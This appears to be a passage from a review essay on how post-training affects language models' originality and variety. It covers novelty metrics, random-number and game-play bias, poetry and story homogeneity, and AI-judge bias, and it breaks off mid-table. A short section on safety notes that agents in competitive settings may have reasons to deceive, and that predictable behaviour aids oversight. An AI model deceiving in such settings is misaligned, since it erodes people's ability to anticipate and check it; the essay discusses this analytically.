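Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine originality with quality. Their measure of originality, $O$, is the share of short word sequences in an output that do not occur in the model's own training data. An AI judge, GPT-4o, rates quality, $Q$. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

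$$N = \frac{2OQ}{O+Q}$$

The harmonic mean of originality and quality stays close to the lower of the two. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. Random words and a proverb recited word for word both score 0, because the first has no quality and the second has no originality.

Padmakumar and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B on 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with household objects. The table shows the averages before and after post-training, with originality measured on sequences of six words. The last column shows the novelty of each task's reference answers. For the story task, AI models wrote those answers.

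| Task | Quality | Originality | Novelty | Novelty of reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.87 | 0.32 → 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Practical problems | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.86 |

Novelty rose on every task, even among the best tenth of the answers, so the gain did not come only from removing the worst ones. Raising the base model's temperature steadily increased originality, but beyond a certain point quality fell so far that novelty fell too.

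The disagreement with Lu and colleagues is about originality itself. The quality test explains the difference between Mohammadi and Shypula, but it cannot explain this one, because originality, taken on its own, rose in all three tasks. Any sensible way of combining it with quality would have favoured the tuned model.

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reason is the comparison text, since they searched the model's own training data and Lu and colleagues searched a general collection from the web. This is probably only part of the answer, because OLMo was one of the models in Lu and colleagues' average and its training data also come largely from the web.

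The tasks may matter more. Lu and colleagues asked for several paragraphs of a novel, which leave more room for stock phrases than a single line of verse. Padmakumar and colleagues' base model had to work out each task from five examples, while their tuned model could follow an instruction. They found the biggest jump in originality in poetry, where they say the task closely matched the format of the tuned model's training. They also note that they compared only one pair of models.

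Sampling settings can add to the confusion. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* that models produce fewer new word sequences when they sample from a restricted set of tokens. Running both measures on the same outputs with the same settings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the tasks.

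Neither study of originality settles whether post-training reduces variety. Padmakumar and colleagues took one answer per prompt, so a tuned model could have done just as well by giving the same original answer every time it received a particular prompt.

### Does a creative thing have to be good?

The philosophical dispute about the value condition underlies the choice of measure. In his discussion of genius in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant argued that because nonsense can be original, works of genius must also be exemplary, so that other people can use them as a standard for judging. Text from a model at a very high temperature fails this test, although it would score very well on the Creativity Index.

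In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how often originally worded phrases are also creative. They had 26 professional writers rate phrases in short passages of fiction, some from *The New Yorker* and some written by language models. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed fresh. For the quarter of phrases with the most unusual wording, about 91% of the ratings were "not creative".

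That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most phrases in any story are ordinary. Only about 7% of all the ratings called a phrase novel, so unusual wording did make a phrase somewhat more likely to be creative. Stronger evidence is that about a quarter of the creative phrases had less unusual wording than average. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists entirely of common words in common combinations. In text by OLMo models, but not in human writing, phrases also fitted their context less well as the wording became more unusual. Rare wording from these models is more likely to be a mistake, which is a good reason to include a quality test when comparing models.

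Hills and Bird would accept that nonsense is not creative but deny that this is because it lacks value. They define creativity in terms of imagination, which can lead to worthless things, such as the useless torture device in their example. Similarly, someone may spend years on a highly inventive proof that turns out to contain a fatal mistake. The proof would fail a check in Lean, but it would be strange to say that the mathematician stopped being creative at the line with the mistake.

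A defender of the value condition can reply that the failed proof and the torture device's design are still valuable because they contain ingenious ideas. This reply preserves the condition but weakens it, because anything inventive would then count as valuable, and the condition would rule out little except nonsense.

Another reply is that without a value condition, endless gibberish from a base model would count as creative. Hills and Bird can answer that random gibberish doesn't come from imagination. But then nobody can tell from a model's outputs, however varied, whether it is creative. Hills and Bird also replace the value condition with a requirement about the process. Mohammadi's definition has neither, so their case for dropping the value condition doesn't support it.

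We could avoid much of the dispute by requiring only that an output make sense and respond to the task, not that it be good. The failed proof and the torture device would meet this condition, but gibberish would not. Shypula and colleagues' test for programs is close to this, since even a program that always returns zero is valid if it runs. Hills and Bird could accept most of the result for programs, though an ingenious program with one missing bracket still fails the test. They would have more reason to object to the result for stories, where the scores depend on how good a judge thinks each story is.

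### Who sets the standard

The quality ratings for stories and poems in these studies come from AI judges, which are also post-trained models. Such a judge might favour the polished style it shares with the tuned models. The criteria may also favour them. Padmakumar and colleagues' judge gave points for coherence, correct grammar and, in poetry, following the instruction, all of which post-training teaches directly. A base model that responds to a request for a poem by writing another request loses marks for not following the instruction, which is weak evidence of how well it can write.

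Padmakumar and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.62. This shows that the judge is useful, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward base or tuned models. A judge that added half a point to every answer from a tuned model could still rank answers much as people do. To detect such a bias, researchers would have to ask people to rate base and tuned outputs without knowing which was which, then check whether the judge overrates one group relative to those ratings.

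Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give a reason to make this check. They trained a base version of Llama 3.1 to summarise news articles by imitating a larger model's summaries. Another AI judge rated the trained model's summaries better than human-written ones in 83% of comparisons, up from 16% for the base model. Training on the larger model's answers also caused mode collapse. The win rate could have risen because the summaries were better or because the judge favoured the kind of summary the larger model writes, and the comparisons can't distinguish between the two.

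Judge bias cannot explain all of the tuned models' advantage, because they also had more effective variety in the programs, which needed no judge. The case that post-training makes models more creative is therefore stronger when quality means only that a program runs than when it depends on taste.

Even a perfectly fair judge who rates one output at a time could miss a lack of variety across outputs. For example, a company that tests a coffee machine on invented customers needs some of them to dislike it. Each of the chat model's enthusiastic reviews could get full marks for fluency and relevance, but the company could read a hundred of them without learning anything about why people might not buy the machine.

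## Llama 3.1 poems and random numbers: is unpredictability a form of creativity?

Being predictable is a fault in some tasks. A goalkeeper who always dives to the left will let in every penalty aimed to the right. West and Potts tested three tasks that they think call for unpredictability: choosing random numbers, playing simple games and writing short poems. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions. Three follow the Tülu recipe, stopping after imitation, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) or after reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's own Instruct model. The base model did best on all three tasks, but only the poetry results are much evidence about creativity.

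### Random numbers

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 answers. If the answers were evenly distributed, each number would appear about 136 times. The base models came fairly close to this, but every post-trained version favoured 7, which people also tend to pick, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The post-trained models scored roughly ten times as high as the base models, or more, on a standard measure of unevenness. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so post-training strengthened an existing bias, much as it did with the river metaphor in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

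West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained models until their next token was at least as random as the base model's, but the numbers these models produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. They think the extra randomness mostly produced invalid answers.

When the models had to give ten numbers at once, the larger Tülu models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did, largely because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base models most often gave three repeats, while every post-trained model most often gave none.

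Ansari (2026) confirmed the main result in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by calculating each number's probability directly from the models instead of counting answers. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model spread probability less evenly. For Llama 3.1 8B choosing from 1 to 30, the share of probability on the wrong numbers rose from 11% to 62%. The preference for 7 depends partly on the range. It was the most likely choice in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models choosing from 1 to 10, but the models had no shared favourite over larger ranges. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini and Qwen3 models still fail to choose randomly with reasoning switched off, and that Qwen3-8B then answered only 42, so reasoning before answering is not the cause.

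A model with no strong preference can easily match an even distribution, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) also tests uneven ones. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were in the wrong place, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Requested probabilities | Base | Meta's Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal options | 0.11 | 0.45 |
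| Fair coin | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The base model's advantage is largest when the options should be equally likely, and it does worse than the tuned model when the target is 70/30. Some of its success in West and Potts's test may come from giving the numbers similar probabilities by default rather than from following the instruction. That can't explain all of the results, because the base versions of Mistral and Qwen beat their tuned versions on the uneven targets too. Jang and colleagues also found that OLMo 2's average error grew at every stage of training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

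### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

In rock-paper-scissors, West and Potts's models played against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move. The program played whatever beat the likeliest one. If that was rock, the program played paper, and the model could win only with scissors. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the likeliest of seven hiding places. The model's expected net score, wins minus losses, is therefore

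$$p_{\text{scissors}} - p_{\text{rock}} \quad\text{in the first game (when rock is likeliest), and}\quad 1-2p_{\max} \quad\text{in the second.}$$

A model that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses by 25 points per 100 rounds. Perfectly even play would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek. The actual net scores, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
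|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, imitation only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, up to DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, though it fell well short of even play. It lost few points from imitation alone at rock-paper-scissors, but about 45 or more at hide-and-seek. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

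No real opponent can read a model's probabilities, but one could learn its habits by watching it play. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. The matching player, who chooses between Top and Bottom, gets a larger prize for one of the matches on Top. It is tempting to choose Top more often as that prize grows, but an opponent can exploit this. If $p$ is the probability of Top and $u$ is the basic prize, the other player has no reason to favour either reply only when

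$$pu + (1-p)\,2u = p\,2u + (1-p)\,u$$

This gives $p = 1/2$. The larger prize does not appear in the equation, so the best mix is half and half however large that prize is. When it was eight times the basic prize, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers. In an earlier experiment, people chose Top 96% of the time.

Several models calculated the right mix of moves but still gave arguments for a single one. The game's prompt did not tell them to randomise, but when a second experiment did, they still nearly always chose the likelier option. A random-number tool reduced their error in that experiment from at least 15 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, opponents had no measurable gain against Haiku and Luna when those models had the tool, but could still gain about 4% to 14% against the other four, some of which often did not use it. Foster tested no base models, so these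 results show that the problem persists in 2026 but not whether post-training causes it.

### The poetry contests

For the poems, West and Potts used the 70-billion-parameter versions of the base model, Meta's Instruct model and the full Tülu model. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowd workers compared random pairs from a set of 15 poems, five per model. In separate tasks, they chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The four topics and three questions made twelve contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 in all. The model that wrote the top-ranked poem won the contest.

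| Model | Originality wins | Pleasantness wins | Preference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally likely to win, the base model's chance of winning all four originality contests would be (1/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but four topics and a few dozen short poems are limited evidence for a claim about creative writing. Each poem also appeared in only eight comparisons on average, so the top place is uncertain.

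Picking only the top poem also favours a model whose poems vary more in quality. Suppose all three models' poems were equally original on average, but the base model's scores were spread twice as widely. If the scores followed a bell curve, the base model would write the top poem in about 70% of contests and win all four about a quarter of the time. West and Potts defend their rule by saying that people usually judge art by its best examples. That is reasonable, but it means the result is about the base model's best poems, and someone has to pick those out from the rest.

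The pleasantness result is weaker than it looks, because a model with the same chance as the others would lose all four contests about 20% of the time. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, which is better evidence that raters disliked them.

Preference had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. With four sets of 15 poems, chance alone typically produces an average correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, so the −0.08 does not show that raters disliked originality. They may have ignored it. Preference tuning on choices like these would reward pleasantness but not originality.

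### Did raters mistake strangeness for originality?

People might call a poem original just because it is odd. *Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories* found that observers' creativity rankings of people's hand movements tracked how irregular the movements were, so irregularity can affect such judgements.

The poems that West and Potts print for two topics suggest that strangeness was not the whole explanation. The winning coffee poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and goes on to receptors and synapses, vocabulary that is unusual for a poem but fits the subject. The winning sleep poem is conventional. Its speaker addresses sleep with "thy" and complains about the world's cares in the style of a Romantic poet. It beat another, much odder poem by the base model, in which the speaker asks to be "kind and unhard."

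The winning sleep poem raises the opposite worry, that it was hardly original. It sounds fresh mainly in comparison with the other poems in the contest. All five of the Instruct model's sleep poems begin with "Softly", and all five of its coffee poems contain the words "Lifting fog". (This count follows the paper's appendix, because the paper credits two of the coffee poems to different models in different places.) Four of the full Tülu model's five sleep poems begin with "In". Raters who saw several of these would probably have welcomed almost anything else, so their judgements may partly reflect the variety of each model's poems. Lu and colleagues compared novels with existing text, but West and Potts did not do this for the poems.

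In people, unusual ideas and creative ones often go together. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* scored people's suggested uses for everyday objects by how far their meaning was from the object's. These scores correlated with human ratings of creativity at 0.91, 0.75 and 0.45 in three samples. *Mathematical Creativity in Adults* found that common answers to mathematical tasks almost never got high creativity ratings, but that many rare answers didn't either. People who are trying to be creative presumably discard most of their nonsensical ideas before answering. A base model hasn't been trained to do this, so its unusual answers are weaker evidence of creativity, as is the unusual wording that Saakyan and colleagues studied in OLMo's text.

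One short prompt also shows only what a post-trained model tends to write. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which experts gave a language model repeated feedback without retraining it. A commercial publisher then released a collection of the model's poems. The experts deserve some of the credit, but the workshop suggests that a model's first four lines about coffee are a poor guide to what it can write.

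### Three abilities, one of them creative

West and Potts use tasks that involve three abilities, but they treat all their results as evidence about a single ability to be unpredictable. A model can have one of the three abilities without the others.

Matching a distribution means giving each answer as often as the task requires, which doesn't always produce variety. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a model that imitates it well will output "heads" almost every time.

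To be hard to exploit, a player must also choose moves in the right proportions and leave no pattern. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each a third of the time, but loses every round to anyone who notices. Exploiting other players takes a different skill, which is spotting patterns rather than hiding them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that leading models beat rock-paper-scissors programs with fixed patterns of play more often than people did.

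Writing originally requires producing something new, but picking a number from 0 to 10 or playing rock in rock-paper-scissors does not. Picking numbers randomly and playing unpredictably are therefore not creative under the standard definition, although an unpredictable move can be useful. Psychologists also often distinguish generating random numbers from thinking creatively. For example, *Creating Well-Being* lists random number generation as a test of executive function and uses a different test for creative thinking.

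Other accounts mostly agree. A random draw involves neither intention nor freedom from the prompt, so it isn't creative on accounts that require either. Pearson and colleagues do count controlled unpredictability as a sign of creative ability, but an even spread of numbers needs little control, so the uneven targets would be a better test. Only Mohammadi's definition of creativity as variety makes the number test a direct measure of it, and by that definition a fair die would be more creative than any of these models. Similarly, a random-number tool greatly improved Claude Haiku 5.5's play, but few people would say the tool made the model more creative.

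The strongest case for a connection between unpredictability and creativity is Campbell and Simonton's view that creativity needs blind variation, which randomness can supply. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* offers some support, since adding random noise to a model's input produced varied and coherent output about as well as raising the temperature did. But on this view, creativity also requires a way to select the good ideas, such as the search that picked AlphaGo's move 37.

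The three abilities might still share a cause. A model that keeps choosing the same number may keep choosing the same opening line for the same reason. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) had a model write a random string first and base its choice on that string. This method made the model harder to beat at rock-paper-scissors and raised its overall variety score on open-ended questions from 4.70 to 6.19. In fiction, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that post-training widened the gap in predictability between models and professional writers in at least 18 of 22 comparisons. But the gap hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and stories from *The New Yorker*.

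*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, including West, 2026) looked for a link between unpredictability and creativity across models. It asked models for samples from 448 random processes and counted how often a statistical test failed to tell a model's 100 answers from real samples. Across seven models, these scores correlated at 0.78 with the usefulness of answers on CREATE, a creativity benchmark, but at −0.21 with a measure of raw variety. The positive correlation depends heavily on the two models that did best on both tests, and falls to about 0.25 without them.

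Abaskohi and colleagues also compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. They write that tuning slightly improved how well the models matched the random processes, but the tuned models' scores elsewhere in the paper imply that they matched less well. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate fell from 11.3% to 2.8%. These scores support West and Potts's claim about randomness, but not their claim about poetry.

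### Predictability as a possible gain for safety

West and Potts point out that being worse at games like these may make models safer. Agents mostly need unpredictable strategies in competitive settings, where they may also have reasons to deceive. If people can anticipate a model's behaviour more easily, some of the losses in the tables are benefits. West and Potts also say they are not calling for the public release of untested base models.

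They did not measure this gain, and none of their comparisons isolates safety training. They report that models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard did worse at their tasks, and they suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental. But all the models are versions of Llama 3.1, so this correlation may mostly reflect the difference between base and post-trained models. Foster's results give another reason to doubt that the trade-off is fundamental, since Haiku and Luna needed only a random-number tool to become hard to exploit. They also mean that predictability offers little protection once an agent can run code.

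Unpredictability can also protect people. Foster gives the example of random audits, which discourage tax evasion because nobody knows who will be audited next. An AI auditor that picked some numbers more often than others would be easier to evade. The harm could also spread well beyond one user, because anyone who learned the patterns of one copy of a model could exploit them in the others.

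## Fiction at each stage of training: where variety is lost, and whose variety it is

In *Narrative Flattening*, Zehan Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago followed one model through every training stage to separate the effects of each. They also compared each version with human writers, which matters because the base model doesn't write like a person either.

### Finishing other people's stories

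Li and colleagues took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a series of writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write the rest, five times per opening. The versions were the base model and the models after imitation, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They compared the models' endings with the real ones.

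To measure how evenly a story moves between topics, they calculated how far each sentence was in meaning from the next. Unevenness is the standard deviation of these jumps divided by their average:

$$\text{unevenness} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

A story scores 0 if it moves on by the same amount with every sentence, and scores high if it dwells on one scene and then cuts abruptly to another.

For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which Li and colleagues grouped into conflict, surprise or curiosity, neutral, and other. For style, they used numbers designed to reflect how a text is written rather than what it is about, and measured how widely the stories were spread. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

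| Who wrote the ending | Unevenness of topic jumps | Difference from human | Spread of style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.105 | | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | −8% | 6.03 |
| After imitation | 0.089 | −15% | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | −22% | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | −22% | 0.52 |

The final model's jumps between topics were, on average, slightly larger than the human ones, but they varied less in size.

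The base model's styles were about six times as spread out as those of the human writers. Imitation caused most of the loss of variety relative to the base model, but it only removed variety above the human level, and DPO then pushed variety below that level. The base model's extra variety is not obviously worth having, since some of it may be run-on or badly punctuated text. Its endings averaged 498 words in only 12 sentences, compared with 875 words in 56 sentences for the human endings. The spread still shrank after post-training when Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of sentences.

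The first drop is also hard to interpret because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the change between the base model and the imitation stage to format and training together. The later versions all had the same format, so the fall from 0.84 to about 0.5 is better evidence about the effect of training.

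The five endings that a model wrote for the same opening lost most of their variety later in training. Their spread was still 83% of the base model's level after imitation, but around 40% after DPO and reinforcement learning. Someone who reads one ending to each of many stories would therefore notice most of the change at the imitation stage, while someone who asks for several endings to one story would notice it at the DPO stage.

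Post-training also made the endings depend less on the kind of story the model was finishing. In the human endings, conflict, surprise or curiosity appeared in 41% of sentences in *The New Yorker*, 27% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar. The gap between the highest and lowest collections was 17.8 percentage points in the human endings and 3.3 in the final model's. The largest distance in style between any two collections fell from 0.61 to 0.01. *The New Yorker* lost the most because its stories were furthest from the model's default, so a test on StoryStar alone would have found a much smaller problem.

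### Flattening or editing?

A magazine editor might also cut melodrama and make a writer's style more consistent. Li and colleagues consider whether post-training does the same thing, and reject the idea for two reasons. The first is that the final model overshoots, ending up further from human levels of emotion than the base model was, on the muted side. Their own figures for *The New Yorker* don't support this:

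| Share of sentences | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

On conflict and on surprise or curiosity, the final model overshoots the human level but is still closer to it than the base model is. On neutral sentences, the two models are equally far from the human level. Li and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was between 55% and 68% in the base versions and between 33% and 39% in the tuned ones, so all three tuned versions were closer to the human 41%. The classifier put only 66% of test sentences in the right group, so small differences mean little.

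Their second reason is stronger. *The New Yorker*'s stories are professionally edited, and post-training moved the model's style away from theirs. On a scale where 0 means no difference from the human stories, the distance rose from 0.25 for the base model to 0.41 after imitation and about 0.52 after the later stages. The base model scored well partly because its output was so scattered that some of it overlapped with human writing. Li and colleagues acknowledge, though, that one magazine's taste doesn't represent all literary fiction. They also didn't ask any readers, so their results show that the endings became more uniform, but not that people find them duller.

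### Which stage is responsible?

Li and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues found that the division of the loss between imitation and DPO changes with the training data, so the split in Li and colleagues' results does not hold for every model. They compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data, and a third group of models that had only reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

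| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version imitated answers from two AI models, and the Instruct version imitated answers from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the narrower source explains the reasoning version's steeper early loss of variety, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the reasoning version's imitation stage, so further training on broader data brought some variety back. But both versions ended with about the same variety, and two versions are too few to show that the range of sources caused the difference in early loss. Testing that would take experiments that change one part of training at a time.

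Reinforcement learning alone preserved nearly all the variety, but it didn't improve the stories. An AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's only about half the time.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Repeated words and names might be easier to trace to their source than more general kinds of sameness. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 27%. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

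These words are not common in human fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno therefore searched Olmo 3's public training data. The words were rare in the web text and appeared in fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data. That share rose with each stage of post-training, from 3.0% of stories in the imitation data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

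Li and colleagues cite this work as tracing the recurring names to preference data. Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious. They conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain why these words dominate, because even 10.9% is far below 88.3%.

Preference tuning could close such a gap because it can greatly amplify a small advantage. A 148-fold increase in the odds, as in the earlier Llama 2 example, would raise a kind of story from 4% to 86% of the output. Olmo was trained differently, so this shows only that a slight preference could be enough.

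It is still unclear why anyone would prefer lighthouses. Raters may like familiar text, or, as Hamilton and Mimno suggest, training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Many of the stories in Olmo's post-training data contain one or the other, whereas a lighthouse keeper is an inoffensive character. If they are right, part of the sameness comes from safety training in the narrow sense, but they leave testing this to future work.

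### One good story and sixteen similar ones

So far, "variety" has meant both changes within a story and differences between stories. The differences between stories can shrink even as every story improves. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt and calculated how many completely different stories would give the same amount of variety. They found 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the two finished models. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The judge may have inflated that figure by favoring polished writing, but this bias would have to be enormous to reverse the result.

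People also produce much more varied stories than finished models do. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), D K and Hatzel compared stories by ten models with stories that amateur writers on Reddit had written for the same 44 prompts. They took one story and asked which of two others had the more similar plot. An automated version of this test agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the first story, the test usually chose it, in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the larger models. When the first story was by a person, the test chose another person's story over a model's only 31% of the time.

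This makes sense if models write something close to an average story. If human stories were points around the edge of a circle and the models' stories were at its centre, a point on the edge would be closer to the centre than to a randomly chosen point on the edge two times out of three. Each model story can therefore look quite human, even though a hundred of them are much more alike than stories by a hundred people.

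D K and Hatzel left out the base model because its stories were incoherent, so they could not measure the total effect of post-training. In the later stages of a small OLMo model, the version after imitation training repeated itself less than the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding for several endings to one story, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used OLMo models.

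Members of a population can differ in their ideas as well as their plots. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked models to play 150 different people and name the colour they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each simulated person answered twice. If two answers from one person differ as much as answers from different people, the simulated population is no more varied than one person answering repeatedly. Real people scored 15.8 on the resulting measure of individual difference, and no model came close.

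Most of these comparisons were between a model trained by imitation and one that had also had preference tuning, so they largely isolate its effect. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, though one pair of Gemma models was an exception when the temperature was raised. Preference tuning therefore made simulated people more alike, but it explains very little of the gap between models and real people.

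### Would several models give more variety than one?

If each model tends to repeat its own story, readers could recover some variety by using several models, though less than people expect, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. The average similarity in meaning between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, where 1 is identical. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

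These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same question have something in common. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline makes the models look more alike than they are. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

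Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a small human baseline of about three people per prompt. Models' answers were more alike than people's in almost all languages, and the exceptions involved very small models that had started to produce gibberish. With so few people, the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

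Even with a good baseline, one similarity score may hide important differences. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to 18 models. For each measure they calculated the average difference $D$ between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any prompt, and combined them:

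$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between models}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same model}}}$$

A score of 1 means that answers from two models are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means that they are as different as random answers. The score for overall meaning was 0.905, based on differences of 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between models and 0.101 between answers from one model. The score was 0.341 for exact wording and only about 0.1 for how answers open and close, so models say similar things but in different words and formats.

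The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of whole answers and found that outputs had grown more alike over three years of releases. Using the same measure, Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but when they matched answers sentence by sentence, it rose by 9.6%. The sentence-level measure agreed better with human judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42). Over the same period, each model became more repetitive on most measures.

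Using several models should therefore give more variety than asking one model repeatedly, though perhaps more in the details than in the main idea. Post-training also affects this variety. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages and found that the distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after imitation to 0.172 after DPO. Meanwhile, the two models grew more different in how they used headings and how they opened and closed their answers, so someone glancing at both might mistake them for independent opinions.

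### Who bears the cost

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, showed how a language model's help can benefit some people and disadvantage others. In their experiment, some writers could get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers rated these stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories were more alike than those written without help. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group is worse off.

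Suppose five writers submit stories to a magazine. Working alone, they write five stories with different plots, which readers rate 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. With an assistant, any of them can write a lighthouse story that readers rate 8. Suppose also that a second lighthouse story in the same issue is worth nothing to someone who has read the first.

| Writers using the assistant | Average rating of a single story | Value of the whole issue |
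|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 29 |
| One (previously rated 5) | 6.4 | 32 |
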